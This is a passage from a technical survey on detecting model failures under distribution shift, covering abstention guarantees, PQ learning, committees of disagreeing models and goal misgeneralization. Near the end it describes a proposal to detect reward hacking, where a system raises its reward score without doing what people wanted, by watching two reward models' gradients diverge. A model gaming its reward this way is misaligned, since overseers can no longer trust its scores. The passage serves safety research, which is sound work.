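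*Reliable prediction*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, applies this to a system that predicts human answers to questions where a single mistake could be catastrophic. The system consults, say, 100 experts, at least one of which is known to be good. If all the experts that have done well so far make predictions within ε of one another, the system outputs one of them. Otherwise it asks the human and scores the experts on the answer. Over time, bad experts either stop making bad predictions or no longer count among those that have done well. According to the article, such guarantees are hard to prove for anything richer than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

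Even intervals fail, for the same reason as rectangles. An opponent can keep presenting new inputs outside the true interval, and the learner must say "I don't know" to every one. Thresholds also fail, because the opponent can always choose an input inside the remaining gap. The opponent's freedom to choose inputs causes this failure, since with random inputs a threshold learner would say "I don't know" about 19 times on average in the first 10,000 inputs.

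*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) considers an intermediate case, a random stream into which an adversary inserts any number of inputs. The learner can abstain on inserted inputs without penalty. If it knows the distribution of the ordinary inputs, its wrong predictions plus its abstentions on ordinary inputs total at most on the order of *d*² log *T* over *T* rounds, where *d* is the VC dimension. The learner has no advance access to the test inputs, but it is told the correct label after every round.

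### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, made the problem tractable in another way. They allow a small rate of errors, and they give the learner unlabelled inputs from the distribution it will face. The name of their model, PQ learning, comes from the training distribution *P* and the test distribution *Q*, which may differ arbitrarily. The learner receives *n* labelled inputs from *P* and *n* unlabelled ones from *Q*. It returns a classifier *h* and a set *S* of inputs on which it is willing to answer. Two quantities measure its performance against the true rule *f*:

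rej_*P* = the probability that an input from *P* lies outside *S*

err_*Q* = the probability that an input from *Q* lies in *S* and *h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

A learner PQ-learns a class if, for all *P* and *Q* and every *f* in the class, rej_*P* + err_*Q* ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of examples polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

The limit on abstention applies to *P*, even though the system will be used on *Q*, because no absolute limit on *Q* is possible. If *Q* consists entirely of unfamiliar inputs, abstaining on all of them may be the right response. The abstention rate on *Q* can exceed the rate on *P* by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs.

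Intervals illustrate how unlabelled test inputs help. If some training inputs lie inside the true interval, its edges must fall in the two gaps on either side of them, so the learner can reject the test inputs in those gaps and make no errors. If no training inputs lie inside, the whole interval fits between two neighbouring training inputs, but the learner can't tell which two. It then rejects the test inputs in every gap that contains more than *k* of them and predicts "outside" everywhere else. It makes at most *k* errors, because the true interval lies within a single gap.

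Suppose the interval contains a model's failures, and 499 evenly spaced training inputs, all labelled "correct", leave 500 gaps. The developer also has 10,000 unlabelled inputs from deployment. If deployment resembles training, each gap contains about 20 of them. With *k* = 100, the learner then rejects nothing, and at most 1% of its answers are wrong. If 3,000 deployment inputs instead fall into one gap, the learner rejects them all, whether or not the model fails there. A learner that allowed no errors would abstain on every new input in both cases.

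### Rejectron step by step

The algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues propose for general classes, Rejectron, looks for rivals to the trained model:

1. Train a classifier *h* that fits the labelled data, and let *S* contain all inputs.
2. Search the class for the rival *c* with the highest score. The score is the fraction of test inputs that lie in *S* and on which *c* and *h* differ, minus Λ times the fraction of training inputs on which they differ.
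3. If the best score is at most ε, stop and return *h* and *S*.
4. Otherwise, remove from *S* every input on which *c* and *h* differ, and go back to step 2.

With Λ = *n* + 1, one difference on the training data outweighs any number of differences on the test data, so the best rival always fits the training labels. An ordinary training procedure can find this rival. The developer builds a dataset with Λ copies of each training input, labelled as *h* labels it, and one copy of each test input still in *S*, given the opposite label to *h*'s. The best rival is the classifier with the fewest errors on this dataset.

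For the tank classifier, *h* might measure brightness. If the unlabelled deployment pictures include many American tanks in sunshine, "tank type" is a rival rule that fits the training data but disagrees with *h* on those pictures, so Rejectron rejects them. It would also reject them if *h* had learned tank type and the rival were brightness. The algorithm doesn't determine which rule is right, but a developer can pass the rejected pictures to a person who can.

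The error limit holds because the true rule is one of the possible rivals. If *h* were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs still in *S*, the true rule would score above ε and the algorithm could not stop.

The limit on abstention comes from the number of rounds. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rivals. None of them differs from *h* on any training input, so the rejected region contains no training inputs. A region defined by so few rivals can contain none of the *n* training inputs only if its probability under *P* is small, at most about *d*/(*n*ε) apart from logarithmic factors. Setting this bound equal to ε gives an overall rate of order √(*d*/*n*).

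The full theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, rej_*P* ≤ ε\* and err_*Q* ≤ 2ε\*, where

ε\* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*)/*n*) + 8 ln(16/δ)/*n*

With *d* = 100, a million examples of each kind and δ = 0.05, the guarantee allows up to 11% abstention on familiar inputs and 22% errors on new ones. To lower the error limit to 1%, a developer would need about 670 million examples of each kind. The constants in such bounds are usually larger than necessary, but the square-root scaling is not just an artifact of the proof. Ordinary learning without a shift has an error of order *d*/*n*, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no PQ learner can match this for every class.

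Suppose, for example, 100 unusual inputs each have probability 1/10,000 in training and 1/100 in deployment, and the model fails on one of them. After 10,000 training examples, about 37 of the 100 will not have appeared. If the input it fails on is among these, the learner can either answer on all 37 and be wrong on 1% of deployment inputs, or reject all 37 and abstain on 0.37% of training inputs. Both figures are far above *d*/*n*, which is 0.01% here, and more unlabelled data would not help.

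Unlabelled test inputs are still needed, because an adversary who finds one error can repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight handwritten lower-case letters. They built a test set in which half the images were barely altered copies of one misclassified example of each letter. SelectiveNet, a neural network that uses only training data to learn when to abstain, had an error rate of 77% on this set, against 0.02% on ordinary letters. A much simplified version of Rejectron kept both errors and needless rejections low. It only learned to tell test images from training images, and rejected the test images that were easiest to tell apart. SelectiveNet did well when capital letters replaced the altered copies, so a natural shift may be easier to handle without test inputs than an adversarial one.

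### Faster rates and milder shifts

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid the square root by setting a price for abstention. An error costs 1 and an abstention costs a smaller amount α. Their algorithm chooses where to abstain so as to minimize the worst cost that any rule in the version space could produce on the test inputs. The expected cost is then at most

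α × (total variation distance between *P* and *Q*) + 2*d* log₂(3*n*)/*n*

With *d* = 100 and a million examples, the second term is 0.4%. If the distance is 10% and an abstention is penalized a tenth as much as an error, the first term adds one percentage point. This is about as good as knowing in advance which inputs are new and abstaining on exactly those. However, the algorithm no longer separately limits abstention on familiar inputs, and the bound holds only on average over random samples.

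Both algorithms assume a training procedure that always finds the best-fitting rule, but finding that rule is computationally intractable even for some very simple classes. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gave the first efficient PQ learners that don't need such a procedure, for classes such as half-spaces and decision trees. These learners assume a well-behaved training distribution, such as a Gaussian, but nothing about the test distribution. The paper also improves a coarser kind of learner, which accepts or rejects a whole test set at once. Earlier versions could reject a test set after a tiny shift, but the new ones tolerate a shift about as large as the target error.

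Without assumptions about the training distribution, rejecting whole test sets is as hard as PQ learning, even for half-spaces. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert any learner that rejects whole test sets into a PQ learner. Whenever the learner rejects a test set, it has partly distinguished test inputs from training inputs. The conversion uses this to split the input space into regions until, in each one, either the learner accepts or nearly all the inputs come from a single source. But there is an efficient PQ learner for half-spaces if it can request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the test set.

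### Stopping partway through a task

An agent's actions affect which inputs it sees next, so one mistake can lead it into increasingly unfamiliar situations. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to this case. The learner sees an expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the expert's situations in a test environment. Its version space consists of the policies that reproduce every recorded action. The learner follows one of these policies and compares each action with those chosen by a small committee of the others, called validators. At the first disagreement, it stops or hands control to the expert.

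In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the coin" would both belong to this version space. A committee containing both would stop the agent as soon as reaching the coin required a move other than going right.

Goel, Pei and Wang prove that, for any tolerance ρ, there is a way to draw at most about 1/ρ validators at random such that, for each policy in the version space, they stop later than that policy alone would have on at most a fraction ρ of test runs, on average. The expert's own policy is in the version space, so the agent usually stops before departing from what the expert would do. The number of validators does not depend on the length of the task or the number of policies. With *n* runs from each environment, the rate of stopping in training and the excess cost before stopping in the test environment (as a share of the maximum cost) are both of order √(log |Π|/*n*), where |Π| is the number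 of policies. By their analysis, applying Rejectron separately to each of *H* steps would require about *H*² times as many runs.

The experiments use an approximation in which the validators are separately trained policies. Each learner had 30 demonstrations, and the expert took over when the learner stopped.

| Task | Change in the test environment | Share of the gap to the expert recovered | Training-environment episodes stopped |
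|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

How the validators were trained often mattered more than how the algorithm chose among them. In BipedalWalker, validators trained to disagree with the agent on unlabelled test runs recovered 51% of the gap, while validators trained only to imitate the same demonstrations recovered 16%. In one version of Freeway, validators trained only to imitate never stopped the agent. Outside Pendulum, a committee chosen at random from the same pool did about as well as the one the algorithm chose. The method recovered none of the gap when a single shove at the start unbalanced the walker, because the situations that followed looked like those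 in training.

### The assumptions in neural networks

Realizability requires a network flexible enough to represent the intended rule, but such a network can usually also represent rules that fit the training data and do almost anything elsewhere. If it can memorize every labelling of its *n* training inputs, its VC dimension *d* is at least *n* by definition, so √(*d*/*n*) is at least 1 and Rejectron's bound is vacuous. If it can memorize the deployment inputs as well, a perfect search will find a rival that matches *h* on all the training data and contradicts it on every deployment input. The system then abstains on all of them, so the limit on abstention no longer holds.

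Developers can avoid this problem by comparing only the rules that training tends to produce. But the intended rule may not be among them, in which case the limit on errors is no longer guaranteed. The system's behaviour may not reveal this. The rival classifiers that Rejectron compares with *h* still match it on the training data, so Rejectron still answers most familiar inputs. Li and colleagues likewise require their limit on "I don't know" answers to hold even when the true rule is outside the class of rules considered, although the predictions may then be wrong.

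If no rule is perfect but some rule errs on at most a fraction η of inputs in both training and deployment, part of the guarantee still holds. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee that its error and abstention rates are both below √(η/8), which is 3.5% when η is 1%. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv's learner answers only when all rules with nearly the lowest training error agree. With high probability, its answers match those of the best rule in the class, but that rule can still be poor if, for example, the class contains only brightness thresholds.

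Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the sharpest limit so far, for suitably structured classes and training distributions. If the learner may abstain on a fraction ρ of training inputs, its error in deployment is at most

λ_test + (λ_train + *e*_min)/ρ + ε

Here λ_train and λ_test are the training and deployment error rates of the rule that minimizes their sum, and *e*_min is the lowest training error of any rule in the class. If λ_train and *e*_min are both 0.1% and ρ is 5%, the middle term is four percentage points, so small training errors can become much larger ones when the distribution changes.

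The second assumption is that the training procedure always finds the best rival. Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, may not do this, and Kalai and Kanade note that reductions of this kind have proved useful with neural networks but lack theoretical guarantees there. If the search misses a rival, Rejectron stops too early and the limit on errors no longer holds. A correct bound on abstention still holds if the rivals it did find match *h* on the training data. The imitators that never stopped the Freeway agent are an example of a search that missed rivals. Finding no disagreement is therefore only as informative as the search was thorough. A better optimizer does not always help, because an unrestricted search over a flexible network finds rivals that disagree with *h* everywhere. In practice, the method's usefulness depends on which rivals the training procedure favours,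 which these theorems do not address.

All these guarantees also assume that the right answer for a given input stays the same after training. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a filter for illegal images, which is reliable only while the law stays the same. If the law changes, every rule that fits the old labels may agree on an answer that is now wrong, so even perfect selective classification loses its guarantee of correctness. Unlabelled inputs can't reveal the change, because the images look the same. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' bound, λ_test rises at most in proportion to the share of deployment inputs whose right answer changes, so a change affecting 3% of inputs raises it by at most about three percentage points.

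Finally, PQ learning needs inputs from deployment, and a developer looking for failures before release has few or none. Goldwasser and colleagues' lower bound depends on the smaller of the two samples, so a million training examples can't make up for having only 1,000 deployment inputs. Developers can substitute logs from an earlier model or a limited trial. But if real use differs from the substitute, the limit on errors rises by up to the total variation distance between the two, which nobody can measure before deployment.

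A developer who can sample several plausible settings can run the algorithm on a blend of them. To guarantee a total error of ε across *k* settings, the algorithm must meet a target of ε/(*k* + 1) on the blend. With nine settings, this takes roughly 100 times as much data. The requirement is stricter for agents, because Goel, Pei and Wang's method requires recordings of an expert already working in the new environment. A developer without any deployment inputs can have the system answer only when the whole version space agrees. This keeps the guarantee of correctness, provided the other assumptions hold, but removes any general limit on how often the system abstains.

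## Building a committee whose members learn different rules

A committee can expose a wrong rule only if at least one member has learned a different rule. The easiest way to get several models is to train the same network repeatedly with different random seeds. Developers can also gather models trained on different data or by different companies, or train models to disagree.

| Members | Can reveal | Tend to miss |
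|---|---|---|
| Copies with different random seeds | Failures that depend on luck in training | Shortcuts that every training run finds |
| Models from different data or makers | Shortcuts peculiar to one dataset | Shortcuts present in all the data |
| Models trained to disagree | Rival rules that differ on a chosen set of unlabelled inputs | Rival rules that agree on those inputs |

### Copies that differ only in their random seed

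The random seed sets the chance elements of training, such as a network's starting parameters and the order of its examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave early evidence that these elements matter. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies shared BERT's pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test.

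The researchers then tried sentence pairs that defeat the common shortcut of assuming that one sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other. In each kind of pair below, the second sentence does not follow from the first.

| Illustration | Lowest score | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The guard beside the nurse saw the pilots" / "The pilots saw the nurse" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
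| "The nurse thanked the pilot" / "The pilot thanked the nurse" | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| "The nurse was thanked by the pilot" / "The nurse thanked the pilot" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

On pairs with subject and object swapped, the best and worst copies disagreed 66% of the time, so comparing them would have exposed two thirds of the worst copy's errors. On passive sentences, nearly every copy failed nearly every time, so two copies disagreed on average on at most about 2% of these pairs.

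Adding more copies doesn't remove errors that all of them share. All 100 copies got the same 526 of the standard test's 9,815 examples wrong. That is about a third of the errors an average copy made, although some of the 526 arguably had incorrect labels. The 100 copies also learned roughly two rules for this shortcut. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that used sentence structure and another that treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words.

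D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found similar variation in production-grade systems. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from a single pretrained network. Within each group, the standard deviation of ImageNet accuracy was only about a tenth of a percentage point. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation for the ResNet-50 copies was 2.4 points, and a copy's ImageNet accuracy was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on those images.

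The researchers also measured how often two copies disagreed, including on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. When two copies disagree, at least one is wrong. The error and disagreement rates therefore limit coverage, the fraction of a model's errors that disagreement with another model exposes.

| On ObjectNet | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 74.1% | 48.0% |
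| Average disagreement between two copies | 50.9% | 25.3% |
| Coverage implied by these figures | 34–69% | 26–53% |

Two copies of BiT make the same mistake in at least 47% of the cases where one of them is wrong. Disagreement was still a good warning that the inputs had changed, since the disagreement rate on ImageNet itself was only 16.0% for ResNet-50 and 6.4% for BiT.

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, using images from four types of camera. The two copies they compared in detail gave about equally reliable probabilities on all four types, but clearly differed in reliability on a fifth. Comparing the copies' outputs on unlabelled images from the fifth camera could have warned a developer of this difference before doctors had labelled any.

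### The preference for simple features

Changing the random seed helps less when one rule is much easier to learn than the others. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images that show a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. In training, a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. The researchers shuffled one half at a time between images to see which half the networks used. Shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the vehicles made no difference, which showed that the networks had learned to use only the digits.

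The researchers measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In their synthetic data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it allowed at most 95% accuracy and more complex features allowed 100%. Morwani, Batra and colleagues later defined this preference rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023).

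Training several networks independently did not solve the problem, since each is biased toward the same rule. A plausible way to reconcile this with the BERT results is that chance determines which rule a network learns when several are about equally easy to learn, but every run learns the same rule when it is much simpler than the others.

A single model's uncertainty cannot replace a committee either. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a spurious feature a model has learned also shapes its uncertainty. The same was true of the brightness classifier's confidence scores.

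Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, give another reason to expect agreement between independently trained models. They study models that predict numbers, and measure disagreement as the average squared difference between two predictions. If *f̄* is the average of models *f*₁ and *f*₂, and MSE is the mean squared error, then

*D*(*f*₁, *f*₂) = 2(MSE(*f*₁) + MSE(*f*₂) − 2 MSE(*f̄*))

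Two models can therefore differ greatly only if averaging them would greatly reduce the error. A network with 2*n* internal units can represent the average of any two networks with *n* units each. Let *R*ₙ be the lowest error any network of size *n* can achieve. If both models come within ε of it, then

*D*(*f*₁, *f*₂) ≤ 4(*R*ₙ − *R*₂ₙ + ε)

Suppose doubling the size lowers the best error from 0.050 to 0.048, and ε is negligible. Then *D* is at most 0.008. If the models answer yes-or-no questions with 1 or 0, they disagree on at most 0.8% of inputs.

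Under the theorem, two inaccurate models must agree about as closely as two accurate ones if doubling their size would barely help. The theorem applies only to inputs from the training distribution, so it is compatible with the large disagreements on ObjectNet. Training models well already tends to make them agree on ordinary test data, so that agreement is poor evidence about whether a committee's members have learned the same rule.

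### Different data and different makers

Splitting one dataset at random among the members does little to make them learn different rules. If every Soviet tank in the full dataset appears in sunshine, the same is true in each part. Eaton and colleagues' theorem predicts that models will agree even when each has its own random sample.

Data from a new source helps if it breaks the misleading correlation. A second photographer who visits the tanks on another day might do this by accident. But some correlations have the same cause everywhere, so they recur in data from new sources. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) mentions a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain and then fail on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. X-rays from a second hospital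 would probably show drains too.

In other cases, the wrong rule fits the training data better than the intended one. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. If the doctors used information that the photograph doesn't show, a rule that ignores the ink can't match the labels as well. A committee that admits only the best-fitting models will then exclude the intended rule. To include it, a developer must accept a member with somewhat lower training accuracy, or mask the ink in that member's training images.

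Models from different companies may differ in architecture, data and fine-tuning, but much of their training text can overlap. Eaton and colleagues cite a study of 50 language models that agreed much more often than they would if their errors were random. Using models from different companies therefore adds some variety, but nobody has chosen that variety to separate the rules that matter for a particular task.

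### Training models to disagree

Lee and colleagues designed a method that searches directly for different rules. In their running example, a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand can reach perfect accuracy by recognizing either the animal or the background. The method also needs unlabelled pictures from the setting where the model will work (the target set), and some of these must show unusual combinations, such as cows on sand.

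A single network processes each picture and passes the result to several small output layers, or heads, each of which gives its own answer. Training minimizes

Σ*ᵢ* *L*_fit(*fᵢ*) + λ₁ Σ*ᵢ*≠*ⱼ* *L*_MI(*fᵢ*, *fⱼ*) + λ₂ Σ*ᵢ* *L*_reg(*fᵢ*)

where *fᵢ* is the answer of head *i*, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the last two terms:

- *L*_fit is the usual training loss, which makes every head classify the labelled pictures correctly.
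- *L*_MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the target set. It measures how much knowing one answer helps to predict the other, and is zero when the answers are statistically independent.
- *L*_reg compares how often a head gives each answer on the target set with an expected proportion, such as the one in the training data.

Asking the heads simply to contradict each other would not be enough. A head that always gives the opposite of the background head's answer still depends entirely on the background. Suppose the target set contains equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, and one head already classifies by background. The second head might then do any of the following on these pictures:

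| Second head's rule | Disagreement with the background head | Mutual information | *L*_reg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0% | 1 bit | 0 |
| Opposite of background | 100% | 1 bit | 0 |
| Always "cow" | 50% | 0 | 1 bit |
| Animal | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Arbitrary labels, half of them "cow" | 50% | about 0 | 0 |

The mutual information term penalizes opposing the background head as heavily as copying it, and the third term penalizes giving one answer to everything. The animal rule avoids both penalties, but so do arbitrary labels if the network is flexible enough to memorize them. Since the loss doesn't favour either, the method relies on the network's tendency to learn simple rules, the same tendency that makes ordinary copies converge on the background.

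Once the heads have diverged, the developer ranks the target pictures by the total difference between the heads' answers, asks a person to label the top few, and keeps the head with the most correct answers. One labeled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between the animal and background heads. A random target picture would distinguish them only half the time, since they agree on the rest. The developer can instead inspect which part of a picture each head responds to and choose one without any new labels.

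Lee and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, which contains pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. In one version, they removed every training picture with an unusual background. They then measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

| Method (two members each) | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two independently trained networks | 34.8% |
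| The same, using labels to choose the better one | 36.0% |
| Models trained to have dissimilar gradients | 33.4% |
| Diversify and Disambiguate | 82.4% |

Labels hardly helped the independent networks, because neither had learned a good rule to choose. In the same setting, Diversify and Disambiguate did better with four labelled target pictures than two other methods did with 128. One method added the labelled pictures to the ordinary training set, and the other used them to retrain a network's last layer. Part of Diversify and Disambiguate's advantage comes from its unlabelled pictures, which showed the unusual combinations that the other two methods saw only in their labelled examples.

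The standard version of Waterbirds includes a few unusual combinations in training. On this version, when the researchers tuned each method without information about the groups, Diversify and Disambiguate had a worst-group accuracy of 81.0%, compared with 62.5% for the best of three earlier methods. With that information, it scored 85.6% and the best earlier method scored 86.7%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, Diversify and Disambiguate scored 55.0% either way, while the best earlier method scored 40.6% without group information and 81.1% with it. So Diversify and Disambiguate is most useful to a developer who doesn't know which combinations to worry about, but even then it may find only a mediocre rule.

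### Choosing the unlabelled inputs

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the models one after another. The first learns in the usual way. The second must fit the same labelled data and also minimize, on unlabelled inputs,

−log(*p*₁(0) *p*₂(1) + *p*₁(1) *p*₂(0))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to each class. The expression in brackets is the probability that answers drawn independently from the two models would differ, so this method does reward plain opposition. It works when the unlabelled inputs all set the two features against each other. If every picture shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass, contradicting the background means identifying the animal. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a version of this for two features that each take two values.

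The two methods therefore need different unlabelled data. Independence suits a balanced mixture, while opposition suits a set made up entirely of conflicts. If only 10% of the cow and camel pictures show unusual combinations, the animal and background heads still share 0.53 bits of information, and training for independence will push them away from the two rules the developer wants. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that such methods are highly sensitive to the unlabelled data. Each did well near its own best mixture but could do much worse away from it, and training more models did not fix this.

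Pagliardini and colleagues found the same dependence. They used images like Shah's, with a digit beside a car or truck. An ordinary network scored 50.0%, no better than chance, when the digit was no longer informative. The better of two models trained to disagree on unlabelled images scored 73.3% when those images also showed cars and trucks, but only 58.0% when they showed other things, such as frogs and cats. For detecting cancer in tissue images from a new hospital, training to disagree raised the score from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from that hospital, and to 88.8% with unlabelled images from another.

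The unlabelled data can even create a new shortcut. If they look clearly different from the training data, the second model can learn to tell the two apart and contradict the first model only on the unlabelled data. It then disagrees as required without learning anything new about cows or camels.

Some researchers create a substitute for unlabelled deployment data. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes a classifier for aerial and satellite images. The researchers blur each training image with a probability of 30%, and train the classifier's heads to be correct on clear images and to differ on blurred ones. This may help detect degraded images, but a photo of a cow in the desert can be sharp, so the heads might still agree on it.

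Building such a committee is harder still for language models. The thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) presents a way to make networks learn more varied features without any such data, but its assumptions failed on language modelling. For image classifiers, a designer can hide the background or change the colours, but the equivalent for a model that answers any question in text is much less clear.

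### Agents and missing features

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to the agent that runs past the coin. The system starts from the usual training levels, then explores 50 new levels where the coin may be anywhere, recording the first 50 steps of each without receiving any reward. From this material, it produces two hypotheses about what earns the reward, which turned out to be reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person can then look at a high-scoring image for each hypothesis and choose between them, which provides one bit of information. The agent trains further on the new levels using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

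| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Trained on the average of both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| Trained on the hypothesis a person chose | 71.7% |

The row for random moves is important because an agent often hits the coin by accident while crossing the level. The standard agent scored 3.6 points above that baseline, and the agent with human feedback scored 16.2 points above it. Trying to satisfy both hypotheses helped even without feedback. But the test covered only one game, and the algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it found the two hypotheses.

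Detecting the ambiguity from inside a trained agent has proved harder. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent request the next move from an expert when it was uncertain. They measured uncertainty in five ways from the probabilities the agent gave to its possible moves. With these measures, the agent asked most often at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better, because some requests then came early enough to help. Using a detector of unusual internal states to trigger requests worked only about as well as asking at random.

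The researchers then tested whether the agent's internal state contained any information about the coin. They trained two controllers to decide when to call the expert, this time on levels with the coin in random places. One received the screen as input, and the other received only the agent's internal state.

| Controller's input | Requests when the coin was visible | Requests when it was not |
|---|---|---|
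| The screen | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal state | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The controller that saw the screen learned to call for help when the coin appeared, while the other learned to call for help near ledges, where coins often lay. This suggests that the agent had learned to discard information about the coin altogether, probably because noticing it never brought extra reward.

Models cannot systematically disagree over a feature that none of them represents. If a developer freezes an existing network and trains several heads on its output, no head can use a feature that the network has dropped. Pagliardini and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method of this kind and instead train a complete network for each committee member. Lee and colleagues share most of the network between heads but keep training it, so training the heads to differ can introduce new features. Armstrong's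 system likewise formed its hypotheses from images of the game rather than from the internal state of an agent that had learned to ignore the coin.

A developer can also force members to use different features by restricting the inputs each one receives. In its research agenda, the UK AISI proposes doing this with reward models, which score an AI system's outputs during training as a substitute for human judgement. The system may produce outputs that score highly but aren't what people wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. The UK AISI suggests training two reward models on separate sets of features and monitoring their gradients, the directions in which each would push the system's behaviour. The aim is to find out whether a sudden divergence predicts that reward hacking is about to begin.

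For instance, one reward model might score an answer's style and the other might score the results of running its code. Both would reward improvement early in training, when better answers are also better presented. If the system later improved only its presentation, the two models' gradients would point in different directions. The agenda lists this as an open problem and reports no results. Using separate features also can't correct a mistake in the human ratings that both models learn from. If raters reward confident answers, one reward model may learn this from the wording and the other from the lack of error checks in the code.

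### Testing the committee with a planted ambiguity

A developer can test a way of building committees on an ambiguity whose two solutions are already known. Waterbirds without the unusual backgrounds is a test of this kind, and so are Shah's images of digits and vehicles. The same can be done with the developer's own data:

1. Choose two features that people can easily tell apart, and remove training examples until each feature predicts the label perfectly.
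2. Build a committee from the reduced data, using exactly the procedure planned for the real one.
3. Show it inputs on which the two features conflict, and check that the members split.
4. Show it ordinary inputs on which the features match, and check that the members agree. A committee that splits on everything would also pass step 3.

For example, suppose a model should approve refund requests for damaged goods and refuse the rest. The developer trains the committee on data where every request to approve is polite and every request to refuse is rude, then gives it a rude request about a broken lamp. If every member refuses it, they have all learned the same rule, "approve polite customers". Shuffling one feature between requests, as Shah and colleagues did with their digits, shows which feature each member relies on.

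The choice of unlabelled data can make this test too easy. In the Waterbirds experiment, the unlabelled pictures included many of the conflicts the heads had to detect. A developer who adds hundreds of rude but valid requests to the unlabelled pool is using knowledge they wouldn't have about an ambiguity they didn't suspect. A fairer test keeps such cases as rare as they are in the data the developer would use in practice.

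One planted ambiguity is also too few, because a procedure may find an easy alternative rule and miss a harder one. If a procedure splits on all ten ambiguities drawn at random from a broad collection, the developer can be 95% confident that it would split on at least 74% of that collection. This figure doesn't apply to ambiguities unlike those in the collection, and people can only plant the kinds they have thought of.

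Ready-made models from different companies are harder to test in this way because a developer can't repeat their original training. Fine-tuning each model on the ambiguous data shows whether they interpret new examples differently, but not whether they learned different rules during their original training.

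## Finding the inputs that split the committee and judging them

Once the members of a committee have learned different rules, a developer has to find inputs on which those rules give different outputs. Computers can do most of this search, but people or other trusted judges have to decide which output is right.

### Three ways to search

The simplest method is to run every member on a large pool of realistic inputs, such as logged requests to an earlier model, and keep the ones on which the outputs differ. It needs no labels, and it works even with models whose internals the developer can't inspect. But a pool contains few examples of anything rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 triggers a failure, and the committee splits on half of the failing requests and 1% of the others. A pool of a million requests then yields about 10,000 disagreements, 50 of which involve a failure. Judges who reviewed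 these in random order would find about one failure per 200 requests. That is 50 times the rate from sampling the pool directly, but a developer who has time for 500 judgements would expect to find only two or three failures.

If the developer has the networks' weights and the inputs are continuous, like the brightness of pixels, a program can construct an input on which the networks disagree. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the networks' outputs, changes the pixels to move the outputs further apart, and repeats until the networks give different answers. DeepXplore, a testing system that Pei and colleagues published in 2017, started from inputs on which several networks agreed and altered them, for instance by changing the lighting, until one network gave a different answer from the others. In 2020 Golan and colleagues made "controversial stimuli", images that two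 networks confidently put in different classes, and asked people to classify them to find out which network's judgements were closer to human ones.

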